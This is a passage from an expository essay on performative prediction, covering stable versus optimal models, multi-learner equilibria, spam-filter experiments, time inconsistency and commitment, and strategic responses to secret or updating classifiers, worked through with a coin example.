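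### Sharing the coin

Suppose that n learners predict the same coin, and its lean responds to their average prediction:

a = b + ε × (θ_1 + … + θ_n)/n.

In a stable equilibrium, every learner predicts the actual lean, so θ_i = a. This gives θ = b/(1 − ε), about 0.143, for any number of learners.

A learner that anticipates its own effect knows that raising θ_i by one unit raises the lean by only ε/n. The slope of its loss is therefore

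2(θ_i − a) − 2(ε/n)θ_i.

Setting this to zero gives θ_i(1 − ε/n) = a, so all the learners choose the same θ and the lean is b + εθ. Solving for θ gives

θ = b/(1 − ε − ε/n).

| Number of learners | Anticipating equilibrium θ | Each learner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.2250 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.2269 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.2285 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.2291 |
| Limit as n grows | 0.143 | 0.2296 |

With one learner, this is the optimal model. As the number of learners grows, it approaches the stable model, because each learner has less influence on the data. This partly reflects market power, but the arithmetic is the same as for a population with memory. Five learners end up at the same model as a single short-sighted learner who sees a fifth of the population's response immediately, because in both cases a learner takes into account only a fifth of the effect that models have on the data.

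The learners would all do better by steering together. Piliouras and Yu define an optimal set of models as one that minimizes the learners' total loss, which here means 0.25 for every learner, whatever n is. With two learners at 0.25, however, either can cut its own loss from 0.225 to 0.223 by moving to 0.196, which raises the other's loss to 0.229. Steering makes the coin easier to predict for everyone, but when a learner exaggerates its prediction, the miscalibration adds only to its own loss. In the regression that Piliouras and Yu study, the stable sets of models and the sets with the lowest total loss are the same. The models there shift the outcome's mean but not the noise around it, so steering can't make the outcome more predictable.

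Adding learners can be more disruptive when each brings its own influence than when they divide a fixed amount. Piliouras and Yu also consider this case, which includes hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. They prove that, in some settings, the updates become chaotic once there are enough learners, however small each learner's steps are. Tiny differences in the starting models then lead to very different paths, even though a stable equilibrium exists.

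### How far apart the two equilibria are

In 2024, Yan and Cao, in *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions*, gave what they describe as the first upper bound on the distance between the stable and anticipating equilibria. If all n learners are alike and influence the data equally, their theorem gives

distance ≤ Gε/(μ − √n·Lε),

as long as the denominator is positive. The distance is between the full lists of n models. G limits how fast the loss can change, L limits how fast its slope can change, μ measures how sharply it curves, and ε is the strength of the response. (The simplified formula printed in the paper omits the √n, but it follows from the general theorem.) The bound is zero when the data don't respond, and it grows with ε.

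In the coin example, with θ between 0 and 1/2, G, L and μ are all 2. For one learner, the bound is 0.43 and the actual distance is 0.11. For ten learners, the bound is 5.8 and the actual distance is 0.02. A bound of 5.8 is far larger than the greatest possible distance between two sets of models in that range. With twelve or more learners, the denominator is negative and the theorem does not apply. The bound therefore shows that a weak response keeps the two equilibria close, but it does not reflect that they converge as more learners share the same influence.

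Yan and Cao's simulations suggest that the gap is often small in practice. In a game where five firms choose how much to sell in three markets, their algorithm, which takes the data as given, found models within about 10 percent of the anticipating equilibrium. The gap widened as the response grew stronger, but total revenue was nearly the same.

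## What foresight gains and what it requires

To choose an optimal model, a learner has to know how the population would respond to models the learner has never deployed. That knowledge can be hard to get, and in some problems it has almost no benefit.

### Fitting and steering

In the coin example, the slope of the performative risk had two terms, 2(θ − a) for the fit to the current data and −2εθ for steering. Any smooth problem has the same split:

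slope of PR = fitting term + steering term.

The fitting term is the slope of Risk(θ, D(φ)) in θ with φ held fixed, and the steering term is its slope in φ with θ held fixed. Both slopes are taken at φ = θ. Away from the edges of the range, the fitting term is zero at a stable model, and the two terms add up to zero at an optimal model.

The steering term is the one the learner can't read off its records. Suppose the data have a density p(z; θ) that varies smoothly with the model. Then

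steering term = average over D(θ) of loss(z; θ) × slope of log p(z; θ) in θ.

The learner knows the loss and has a sample of z. But the slope of log p depends on how common each z would be under a slightly different model, and the learner can't determine that from data collected under a single model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version of the split for large changes. Applied to a switch from the stable model to the optimal one, it is

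PR(θ_O) − PR(θ_S) = [Risk(θ_O, D(θ_S)) − Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S))] + [Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) − Risk(θ_O, D(θ_S))].

The first bracket is the change in loss on the old data, which can't be negative because θ_S already fits those data best. The second is the change in loss as the data respond. In the coin example, the first is 0.0115 and the second is −0.0161, for a net change of −0.0046. Any gain over a stable model therefore comes from steering the data, which the learner does by accepting a worse fit to the old data.

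### How large the gain can be

Perdomo and colleagues bound the gain when retraining is sure to converge, which means that ρ is below 1. Their result is

PR(θ_S) − PR(θ_O) ≤ (2G_z L/α) × (G_θ + G_z L).

As before, L measures how far the data move when the model moves by one unit, and α measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. G_z is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and G_θ is the most it can change when the model moves by one unit. The first factor limits the distance between the stable and optimal models. The second limits how much the performative risk can change per unit of that distance, directly through the model (G_θ) and indirectly through the data (G_z L).

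The first factor comes from weighing the two brackets above against each other. If the models are a distance d apart, the fit gets worse by at least αd²/2, because the loss curves upward from its minimum. The data move by at most Ld, so steering lowers the loss by at most G_z Ld. Therefore

gain ≤ G_z Ld − αd²/2.

The gain can't be negative, so d is at most 2G_z L/α.

The same inequality also leads to a tighter bound on the gain. Its right side is largest when d = G_z L/α, which gives

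gain ≤ (G_z L)²/(2α).

This version doesn't involve G_θ, and it shows that the possible gain shrinks with the square of the response. In the coin example with θ between 0 and 1/2, G_z = 1, G_θ = 2, α = 2 and L = ε. The actual gain is b²ε²/((1 − 2ε)(1 − ε)²).

| Response ε | Perdomo and colleagues' bound | Tighter bound | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.0225 | 0.0046 |
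| 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.0400 | 0.0222 |

A model that always predicts even odds has a loss of only 0.25, so the original bound is too loose to be useful for the last two rows. The actual gain rises from almost nothing to about a tenth of the stable model's loss. A lender with good reason to think borrowers respond weakly can retrain and lose very little.

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with real credit records in which borrowers could manipulate two features. When borrowers responded weakly to the model, the stable model was close to the optimal one, but when they responded strongly, retraining oscillated and never reached a stable model. The gain from foresight is then the difference in performance between the optimal model and all the models in the cycle. That gain can be much larger, as it was in the threshold example where one applicant in ten never games.

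### When foresight gains nothing

Foresight can't improve on a stable model if steering the population has no effect on the loss. This happens when the population doesn't respond to the model. It also happens when the data respond without becoming any easier to predict, as in Piliouras and Yu's regression, or respond in the same way to all nearby models, as in Zrnic and colleagues' regression.

In each case the steering term is zero at the stable model, so the slope of the performative risk is zero there too. If the performative risk is convex, the stable model is therefore optimal. Without convexity, the stable model might be the worst choice, as in the coin example with b = 0 and ε = 0.7. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the performative risk can curve downward even when the loss is strongly convex and ρ is below 1.

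### The cost of a wrong forecast

Suppose a learner in the coin example knows that b = 0.1 but has to guess ε, whose true value is still 0.3. If it guesses e, it deploys b/(1 − 2e).

| Believed response e | Model deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.2340 |
| 0.15 | 0.143 | 0.2296 |
| 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.2278 |
| 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.2250 |
| 0.36 | 0.357 | 0.2296 |
| 0.38 | 0.417 | 0.2361 |
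| 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.2500 |

The stable model has a risk of 0.2296, so planning ahead helps only if the learner's guess is between 0.15 and 0.36. With a guess of 0.38, the learner does worse than if it had ignored the response and deployed 0.1. With a guess of 0.4, it does no better than a model that always predicts even odds.

Foresight helps as long as the learner underestimates the response by less than half or overestimates it by less than a fifth. The margin is smaller for overestimates because the learner divides by 1 − 2e, which approaches zero as e approaches 1/2, so equal errors in e change the model more as e grows. A learner that isn't sure how strongly the population responds should therefore lean toward a low estimate. Near the stable model, a small step in the right direction is fairly safe, because the fit worsens with the square of the step while the benefit of steering grows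 in proportion to it.

The table also shows that a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. A guess of 0.38 is closer to the truth than 0.2, but it leads to a higher loss. Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, prove a similar result for a different problem, in which the leader has to predict something that no player can affect. For example, a game ranger predicts where the elephants are and then commits to a patrol, while poachers who know the true locations respond to the patrol. Handina and colleagues construct a game in which the more accurate of two predictions gives the leader a lower payoff. They distinguish this from performative prediction because the elephants don't move in response to the forecast.

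They also prove that a player can sometimes do better by planning for a false state than for the true one. This can't happen to a Stackelberg leader that correctly anticipates the follower's response, since its choice for the true state is by definition the best available, but their framework also covers other kinds of equilibrium. In the coin example, the true value of ε always leads to the best model.

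A learner that overestimates ε should soon notice, because at θ = 0.417 it expects a lean of 0.258 and observes 0.225. But this works only if it is sure about b. Suppose it is instead sure that ε = 0.38, and explains each surprise by changing its estimate of b. It then settles at

θ = b/(1 − ε − e) = 0.1/0.32, or about 0.313.

At that model the lean is 0.194, exactly what the learner expects, so new data from the same model won't correct its mistake. The risk is 0.2266, lower than the stable model's. Correcting b limits the damage here, even though the learner is still wrong about ε.

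### Trial deployments

A learner has to compare data collected under different models to estimate the response. If it could measure the lean exactly, two models would be enough. Between the first two rounds of retraining, the model rose by 0.03 and the lean by 0.009, so ε is 0.009/0.03 = 0.3.

These two models are so close together that after 10,000 tosses with each, the standard error of the estimate of ε is about 0.23, almost as large as ε itself. Later rounds of retraining are even less useful because the models get closer together. If the learner instead deploys 0.1 and 0.4, the standard error after the same number of tosses is about 0.022.

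Both of these models have a risk of 0.234, so the trial adds 0.0044 to the average loss per toss compared with staying at the stable model. The optimal model then reduces the average loss by 0.0046 per toss relative to the stable model. The learner therefore needs about 19,000 tosses at the optimal model to make up for the extra loss from a 20,000-toss trial. A large lender might accept that, but a bank whose loans take years to succeed or fail may find that its borrowers have changed by then.

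*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) proposes performative gradient descent, an algorithm that estimates the steering term during training. The first few updates follow only the fitting term, as in gradual retraining. At each deployment, the learner estimates a few numbers that describe the data distribution. It estimates the steering term from how these numbers change from one model to the next, and from then on follows the sum of both terms.

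The estimate is too low if the population needs time to respond. In the version of the coin where only a fifth of the remaining response arrives in each round, a learner that raises θ and checks the lean after one round will estimate ε at 0.06, while one that waits ten rounds will estimate it at 0.27. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) adapts performative gradient descent to populations with this kind of memory and proves that the new version converges under its assumptions.

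### Ruling out models without trying them

A learner can also rule out some models without deploying them, if it knows a limit on how strongly the data respond. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* starts from the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. A learner in performative prediction sees more than that, because it can score *every* other model θ′ on the data from θ. If θ′ is a distance d away, deploying it would move those data by at most Ld, so

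Risk(θ′, D(θ)) − G_z Ld ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + G_z Ld.

Suppose the learner deploys the stable coin model, knows that ε is at most 0.3, and can measure the lean exactly. A model at distance d from it has a loss of 0.2296 + d² on the current data, so its performative risk is at least 0.2296 + d² − 0.3d. This is above the stable model's risk when d is more than 0.3, so the learner can rule out every θ above 0.443 after a single deployment. A standard bandit method would assume only that the performative risk changes by at most G_θ + G_z L = 2.3 per unit of θ, and it could not rule out any models after this deployment.

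The algorithm in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* repeats this in phases. In each phase, it spreads trial models over the regions not yet ruled out and deploys them one after another, discarding any region whose lower bound on the risk is above the lowest upper bound so far. The next phase uses a finer grid and larger samples. The algorithm doesn't need the performative risk to be convex, and it can't get stuck at a local optimum. It does need a valid upper bound on L, because it might discard the optimal model if that bound is too low.

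The main difficulty is the number of deployments. After T deployments, the average excess risk over the optimal model shrinks roughly like 1/T^(1/(k+2)), where k is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are close to optimal. Halving the guaranteed excess takes 8 times as many deployments if k is 1 and 4,096 times as many if k is 10. When the response is very weak, the rate approaches 1/√T, and the remaining error comes mainly from limited sample sizes.

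The learner can do much better if it knows the form of the response. The same paper considers data that shift by a fixed matrix times the model's parameters. Strategic classification has this form if the learner uses a linear score and people face a quadratic cost for changing their features. The learner estimates the matrix by least squares and deploys the model with the lowest plausible risk given the data. The average excess risk shrinks roughly like 1/√T for any number of parameters, although it is larger with more parameters. This guarantee depends on the shift being linear. If people respond with a jump at a cutoff, the learner may be confident in a poor forecast.

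### When the population knows it is being studied

These methods all assume that the population's response is fixed and that the learner can discover it. But a population with goals might respond differently to a trial if it knows that the learner will use the result.

The coin population with loss C(θ, a) = ½(a − b)² − εθa benefits from more extreme predictions. If the learner tries θ = 0.25, the population can respond as if ε were 0.38, which raises its loss by only about 0.0002 per toss. If the learner then commits to θ = 0.417 and the population returns to its true best response, the population's loss falls from −0.0103 to −0.0203. The learner's loss rises from 0.225 to 0.236, which is higher than it would have been with the stable model.

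*Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) examines repeated games in which one player knows less than the other. Many earlier papers had concluded that the uninformed player can always learn enough from repeated play to get at least her Stackelberg value, the payoff she would get as an informed leader. *Is Knowledge Power?* argues that this conclusion depends heavily on at least one player not being fully rational. If both are rational, repeated play alone may not make up for her lack of information, because the players' actions affect what she learns.

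How much this matters for performative prediction depends on the population. A coin can't mislead the learner at all, and a single borrower has almost no influence on the bank's estimate, so has no reason to accept a loss in order to mislead the bank. The problem is more serious for a learner that faces one large opponent, or a group that can coordinate its answers, such as the drivers who log off together.

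### Early experiments with spam filters

Computer scientists compared Nash and Stackelberg models on real data about a decade before the term "performative prediction" existed. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled a spam filter as a leader and all email senders together as a follower that can rewrite its messages at a cost. They used four collections of email:

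| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email service provider | 169,612 | 2007–2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with added spam | 128,117 | 1999–2006 |
| The researchers' own email | 108,178 | 2005–2010 |
| A public benchmark, TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April–July 2007 |

They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, and repeated this 20 times with different samples. They then split the later messages into 20 consecutive blocks and compared the filters on each block, for a total of 80 comparisons per pair of filters. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. The table includes only statistically significant differences.

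| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Nash vs. ordinary logistic regression | 72 | 0 |
| Stackelberg (logistic) vs. ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg (logistic) vs. Nash | 16 | 14 |
| Stackelberg (linear) vs. Nash | 17 | 33 |
| Stackelberg (worst case) vs. Nash | 2 | 57 |

The three Stackelberg filters differ in what they assume about the senders. In the logistic and linear versions, senders want their messages to get through, but the two versions measure a sender's loss from a blocked message differently. In the worst-case version, senders want to make the filter's loss as high as possible.

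The Nash filter also anticipates a response, by calculating in advance where the two sides would settle instead of retraining after spammers react. It leaves out only the effect of its own choice on the spammers' behavior. Most of the improvement over an ordinary filter came from predicting that the messages would change. The best Stackelberg filter, which also accounts for its own influence, performed about as well as the Nash filter. A wrong assumption about the senders' goals made a much larger difference, as the worst-case filter shows.

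However, the test messages were years-old emails from people who had never encountered these filters. The experiment therefore measures how well each filter performed as spam changed over time, not its performative risk. The advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as Brückner and Scheffer added training data. On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, most of the filters performed about equally well.

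Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, a preprint that appeared in a journal the following year, added a test with simulated senders. In one condition the senders changed nothing, and in the other they made the changes that the Nash equilibrium predicts. These are the average F-measures for logistic regression and its Nash version:

| Collection | Senders change nothing: ordinary filter | Nash filter | Senders respond: ordinary filter | Nash filter |
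|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email service provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' email | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

For the email service provider, the Nash filter loses 0.033 if the senders never respond and gains only 0.013 if they do, so it is better on average only if the chance of a response is above about 72 percent. For the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14 percent. The test also favors the Nash filter, because the simulated senders respond exactly as the filter's design assumes.

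Brückner and colleagues also tried to estimate the cost to senders of changing their messages, which largely determines how much they change them. They trained filters with different assumed costs and tested them on somewhat newer emails. The assumed cost had almost no effect on performance on these emails but mattered much more for later ones. They concluded that the cost is hard to estimate without labeled data from after the senders responded.

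## Whether the learner can keep its commitment

An optimal model usually isn't the best fit to the data it produces. A learner that deploys one will therefore find another model that appears to do better on that data. If the learner switches, it gives up the advantage it gained by leading.

In the coin example, the optimal model is θ = 0.25. It produces a lean of 0.175 and has a loss of 0.225. On the same data, θ = 0.175 has a loss of 0.2194. But once the learner deploys θ = 0.175, the lean falls to 0.1525 and the loss rises to 0.2273. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps refitting.

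| Refits so far | θ | Loss on the old data | Loss after the population responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | – | 0.2250 |
| 1 | 0.1750 | 0.2194 | 0.2273 |
| 2 | 0.1525 | 0.2267 | 0.2288 |
| 3 | 0.1458 | 0.2288 | 0.2293 |
| Many | 0.1429 | 0.2296 | 0.2296 |

Each refit lowers the loss on the data the learner already has (the third by too little to show in the table), but the loss after the response is higher every time. After the first refit, the learner expects a loss of 0.2194 and gets 0.2273. It can easily mistake this gap for ordinary drift in the data and conclude that it needs to retrain again.

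Refitting can do much more damage when people's responses change abruptly. In the threshold example where one applicant in ten never games, a learner that refits at the optimal threshold of 0.7 moves to 0.5, and its error rate rises from 2 to 18 percent.

An optimal model that is also stable, as in Zrnic and colleagues' regression, creates no such temptation.

### Temptation with full knowledge

A learner that knows the distribution map won't make this mistake. It can work out that θ = 0.175 has a performative risk of 0.2273, and it will choose 0.25 every time it reconsiders. If the population responds fully to each new model, understanding that response is enough for the learner to keep its commitment. But even a well-informed learner has a reason to refit in at least two situations.

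One is a slow response. Take the version of the coin in which only a fifth of the remaining response arrives in each round, and suppose the learner switches from 0.25 to 0.175 after the lean has settled. Its loss in round t after the switch is

0.22725 − 0.007875 × 0.8^t.

This is below 0.225 for the first five rounds, and the learner's total loss stays lower through the thirteenth. A manager who expects to change jobs within a year or two might refit even if she knows exactly what will happen later.

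In the other situation, the population responds before the learner applies its model. For example, a university might announce how it will weigh test scores, let applicants spend a year preparing, and then select students by whatever rule it likes. In the coin version, the lean depends on the model the population *expects*. If the population believes an announcement of 0.25, the lean is 0.175, and the learner does best by applying 0.175 instead. Its loss is then 0.2194, and the population does not respond again.

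A population that understands this won't believe the announcement. It will expect a model that the learner would still want to apply after the response, and the only such model is the stable one, which has a loss of 0.2296. The learner would be better off if it couldn't change the model after announcing it, because it could then get a loss of 0.225.

### Rules and discretion

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) used it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* to argue that governments should follow rules instead of choosing the best policy afresh each period.

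Their simplest model has two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on both π₁ and the π₂ they expect. A policy is *consistent* if the government's choice in each period is the best one given what people have already done and given that it will choose later policies the same way. A policy is *optimal* if it is the best complete plan as judged at the start.

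The two policies can differ because π₂ affects x₁. If S is the government's objective, the condition for an optimal π₂ includes a term that the condition for a consistent π₂ leaves out:

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (total effect of x₁ on S).

By the second period, people have already chosen x₁, so a government that reconsiders will ignore this term. The term plays much the same role for the government as the steering term does for a learner.

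Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once there are houses, the government's best policy is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. Patents raise the same problem. Once something has been invented, a government would rather not grant a monopoly on it, but the inventor might not have invented it without expecting a patent.

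Their main example is inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the government wants to minimize inflation² + unemployment².

| Situation | Inflation | Unemployment | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect 0, and the government keeps to 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
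| People expect 0, and the government reconsiders | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| People expect the government to reconsider | 5 | 5 | 50 |

These rows correspond to losses of 0.2250, 0.2194 and 0.2296 in the coin example. In both cases, reconsidering helps only while the other side doesn't expect it.

Kydland and Prescott also describe a process that closely resembles retraining. Economists estimate how people behave, the government adopts the policy that seems best given that behavior, people adjust to the new policy, and economists estimate again. In most of their examples, the process converged to the consistent but suboptimal policy. In some, it didn't converge, and attempts to stabilize the economy made the economy less stable.

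However, they insist that the problem arises because a government can't bind later governments, not because it is shortsighted. A government with a consistent policy takes the whole future into account. This explanation fits the university that can change its rule after applicants have prepared. It fits a bank less well if borrowers respond anew to each model, because that bank's main mistake is overlooking the response.

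The problem can arise even without uncertainty. *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025), which studies games in which players choose when to stop, includes an example with no randomness in which the leader's best plan at the start may no longer be best later. The paper treats the leader as a series of selves at different times and looks for a policy that none of them wants to abandon. Such a policy is credible, but the leader has to give up plans that only commitment could sustain.

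### When the best rule uses the data less

In the coin example, the optimal model exaggerates the effect of the feature. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) finds the opposite when a designer scores people with a linear rule, βx + β₀, and people can manipulate x. The best rule under commitment gives x less weight than the stable rule does. People then manipulate x less, so the data become more informative, and the designer is tempted to give x more weight.

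A small regression shows the pattern. Suppose the learner wants to predict a quantity with variance 1, and people distort the feature that reports it. Some distort it more than others, and the distortion has standard deviation β because a larger weight makes it more worthwhile. After the constant term has removed the average distortion, the learner's loss is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The optimal weight is about 0.59, with a loss of 0.289, while the stable weight is about 0.68, with a loss of 0.318. On the data that the optimal weight produces, the best fit is a weight of 0.74, with a loss of 0.258. But if the learner adopts 0.74, people distort the feature more and the loss rises to 0.370, higher than at the stable weight. With further retraining, the weight oscillates around 0.68 and settles there.

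### Can the population see the commitment?

Commitment also has to be visible if the population responds to what it knows about the model. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) trace two conditions for commitment to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. The commitment has to be irreversible, and the leader has to communicate it reliably.

The second condition is sensitive to even small errors in what the follower observes. In Conitzer's table from the introduction, the leader gets 1 if both players choose at once, but can get 2 by committing to Down, because the follower then chooses Right. Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice through a signal that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play Down, it will treat a signal of "Up" as an error and still choose Right. The leader can then play Up and get 3. So the leader can't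 play Down with certainty in any equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is Up and Left, where the leader gets 1.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's action eliminates the advantage of moving first. In a reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. If the players can randomize, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small.

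In this equilibrium of the game in the table, the leader plays Down 99 percent of the time. A signal of "Up" is then equally likely to be an error or a real Up, so the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. It chooses Left about half the time after that signal, which is just enough to stop the leader from playing Up more often. The leader gets 1.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

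Huck and Müller tested the two predictions with students in a game that creates the same incentives as Conitzer's table. Each condition had 20 leaders and 20 followers, and nobody met the same opponent twice.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who chose the Stackelberg move, round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Noise discouraged leaders at first, especially at 10 percent, but most of them learned to commit anyway. That favors van Damme and Hurkens. (Huck and Müller suspect that leaders without noise changed their moves in later rounds because they were bored.)

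Similar disagreements arise when observing the leader is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if a fully rational follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader, the payoffs are the same as if observation were impossible. A follower that can predict the leader's move has no reason to pay. By contrast, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a randomized equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. So imperfect observation seems to threaten the value of commitment but does not necessarily eliminate it.

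To apply this to the coin, suppose the population gives weight w to the model it observes and 1 − w to the model it expected. Raising θ by one unit then raises the lean by only wε. If the population's expectations are correct in equilibrium, the learner ends up at

θ = b/(1 − ε − wε).

This is the optimal model when w = 1, the stable model when w = 0, and about 0.182 when w = 1/2. A population that is already certain about the model has no reason to pay attention to a noisy signal, so w is 0, which is Bagwell's case.

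None of this matters if the response doesn't depend on beliefs. For example, a high interest rate makes a loan harder to repay whatever the borrower believes. People who game a classifier need to know something about it, but they may be able to study thousands of past decisions instead of a single noisy signal.

### Undisclosed classifiers

Many lenders keep their scoring rules secret, and applicants try to work them out. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention a crowdsourced attempt to reverse-engineer the German credit score SCHUFA from donated data. They study a learner that keeps its classifier f secret, even though f was designed for a population that knows it. People estimate f from examples of its decisions and respond to their estimate, f̂. The *price of opacity* is the learner's error when people respond to f̂ minus its error when they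 respond to f.

Even when applicants estimate the threshold very well, the learner's error rate can be high. In the original threshold example, where everyone games, the optimal threshold is 0.7 and the learner makes no errors. Suppose applicants think it is 0.69. Only 1 percent of the original scores lie between the two thresholds. But qualified applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.69 now raise them to 0.69 at most, and those between 0.69 and 0.7 think they already pass. The learner rejects them all, so its error rate is 20 percent. If applicants instead think the threshold is 0.71, the error rate is only 1 percent.

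Ghalme and colleagues explain that people who game tend to gather near the boundary, where f and f̂ disagree. This disagreement changes the outcome for some people, whom they call the enlargement set. They prove that the learner rejects these people but would have accepted them under full disclosure. In experiments with loan requests, secrecy especially harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

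Secrecy can also reduce the learner's errors. If the learner uses a threshold of 0.5 and applicants know it, enough unqualified applicants reach it to raise the error rate to 20 percent. If applicants think the threshold is 0.49, the unqualified ones stop just short of 0.5 and the learner makes no errors. Secrecy therefore tends to help a learner that hasn't planned for gaming, but if the learner has planned for it, secrecy can ruin the plan.

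A learner can still commit to a classifier it keeps secret, since the classifier can stay in place for years. But secrecy makes people's response harder to predict, because the learner no longer knows f̂, the classifier they are responding to. Ghalme and colleagues point out that the learner causes this problem itself, since it would know f̂ if it published its actual classifier f. If the learner can predict f̂ despite the secrecy, it can plan for the response much as an ordinary leader does.

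### Patient populations and delayed reactions

People who see the model clearly may still not best respond to it if they expect the learner to update it. The coin population does this when it exaggerates its response to a trial. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies how a learner can prevent this kind of deception.

In their model, payoffs are between 0 and 1 in each round, and the follower values a payoff t rounds from now at γ^t times its face value, where γ is below 1. The learner commits in advance to a procedure for updating, which the follower knows. If the learner waits D rounds before it uses what it saw, misleading it now can affect the follower's payoffs only from D rounds on. Those payoffs are worth at most

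γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

The follower therefore won't sacrifice more than this amount today. With a long enough delay, its choices are close to best responses, so the learner is again an effective leader. By contrast, a learner that reacts immediately gives the population a reason to plan around its reaction, as Zrnic and colleagues describe for fast learners.

In the coin example, responding to a trial as if ε were 0.38 costs the population 0.0002 per toss. If the learner believes it, the population gains 0.01 on every later toss. Count each toss as a round, with a trial of one toss and no sampling error. Deception then stops paying when

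0.01 × γ^D/(1 − γ) < 0.0002.

For γ = 0.5, a delay of 7 rounds is enough, but for γ = 0.9 it takes 59. Smaller exaggerations would still be worthwhile, because the loss from an exaggeration shrinks with the square of its size. Delay therefore makes the response only approximately honest, and the learner needs a method that tolerates small errors.

Waiting also slows learning. The learner can implement a delay simply by running D copies of its algorithm in turn, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next move, but this can multiply the total excess loss by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better in several settings by collecting data in batches. For strategic classification, their bound on the average excess loss depends on T(1 − γ), where T is the number of rounds. If people look about ten times as far ahead, 1 − γ is a tenth as large, and the learner needs ten times as many rounds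 for the same guarantee.

The learner also has to keep to the delay, even though it would like to use fresh data as soon as they arrive. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that a third party could hold the data back, so that the delay wouldn't depend on the learner keeping a promise not to look.

### Ways to commit and their costs

Retraining rarely is the simplest way to commit, but it keeps the learner at the optimal model only if the learner also stops choosing each update by its fit to recent data. In the coin example, a single refit moves the learner 70 percent of the way from the optimal model to the stable one, even if the learner refits only once a year.

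Freezing the model altogether avoids this, but the world may change for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the coin's natural lean, b, moves away from 0.1 while the learner stays at θ = 0.25. The frozen model still does better than retraining to the new stable model as long as b is between 0.07 and 0.175. If b falls to 0.05, the frozen model does no better than always predicting even odds. A lender in a steady market might accept this risk, but a spam filter that nobody updates will soon receive messages unlike those it was trained on.

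A learner can avoid much of this loss by committing to an updating rule instead of a fixed model. At the optimal model, θ = a/(1 − ε), so the learner can keep refitting to new data and multiply each refit by 1/(1 − ε), about 1.43, before deploying it. This converges to the optimal model, 0.25, from any starting model, and to the new optimal model if b changes. The learner doesn't need to know ε exactly. If it uses a guess e instead, the rule beats the stable model for any e between 0 and 0.42, whereas a learner that calculates its model once needs a guess between 0.15 and 0.36.

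This is close to what Kydland and Prescott meant by a rule, since their policies could respond to the state of the economy. But the learner's own tests will always show that it could do better on current data by dropping the multiplier, so someone in the organization has to be able to refuse to drop it.

Publishing the rule lets outsiders notice if the learner breaks its promise, and it removes the price of opacity. But it also shows people exactly what to game, so the learner should account for gaming when it chooses the rule. Even after publication, people have little reason to believe the promise if the learner loses nothing by breaking it.

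A regulator can make the promise binding, for example by requiring approval for each change of model. But approval also delays changes that everyone would want, such as corrections after a recession. As a compromise, the regulator could fix a scoring rule for two years and then allow a revision, much as a patent binds the government only for a fixed term. A longer term would give people more reason to rely on the rule but leave it out of date for longer.

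Regulation can also prevent a learner from keeping its optimal model. Suppose a regulator requires predicted risks to match observed ones. The optimal coin model is miscalibrated, so the learner would have to correct it, and keep correcting it as the coin responded, until it reached the stable model.

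## Who manipulates whom

In the coin example, a learner that leads has to make false predictions. In the lender's version, heads stands for a default and X = +1 marks applicants with a poor credit history. The table shows what each model predicts for those applicants and how often they default.

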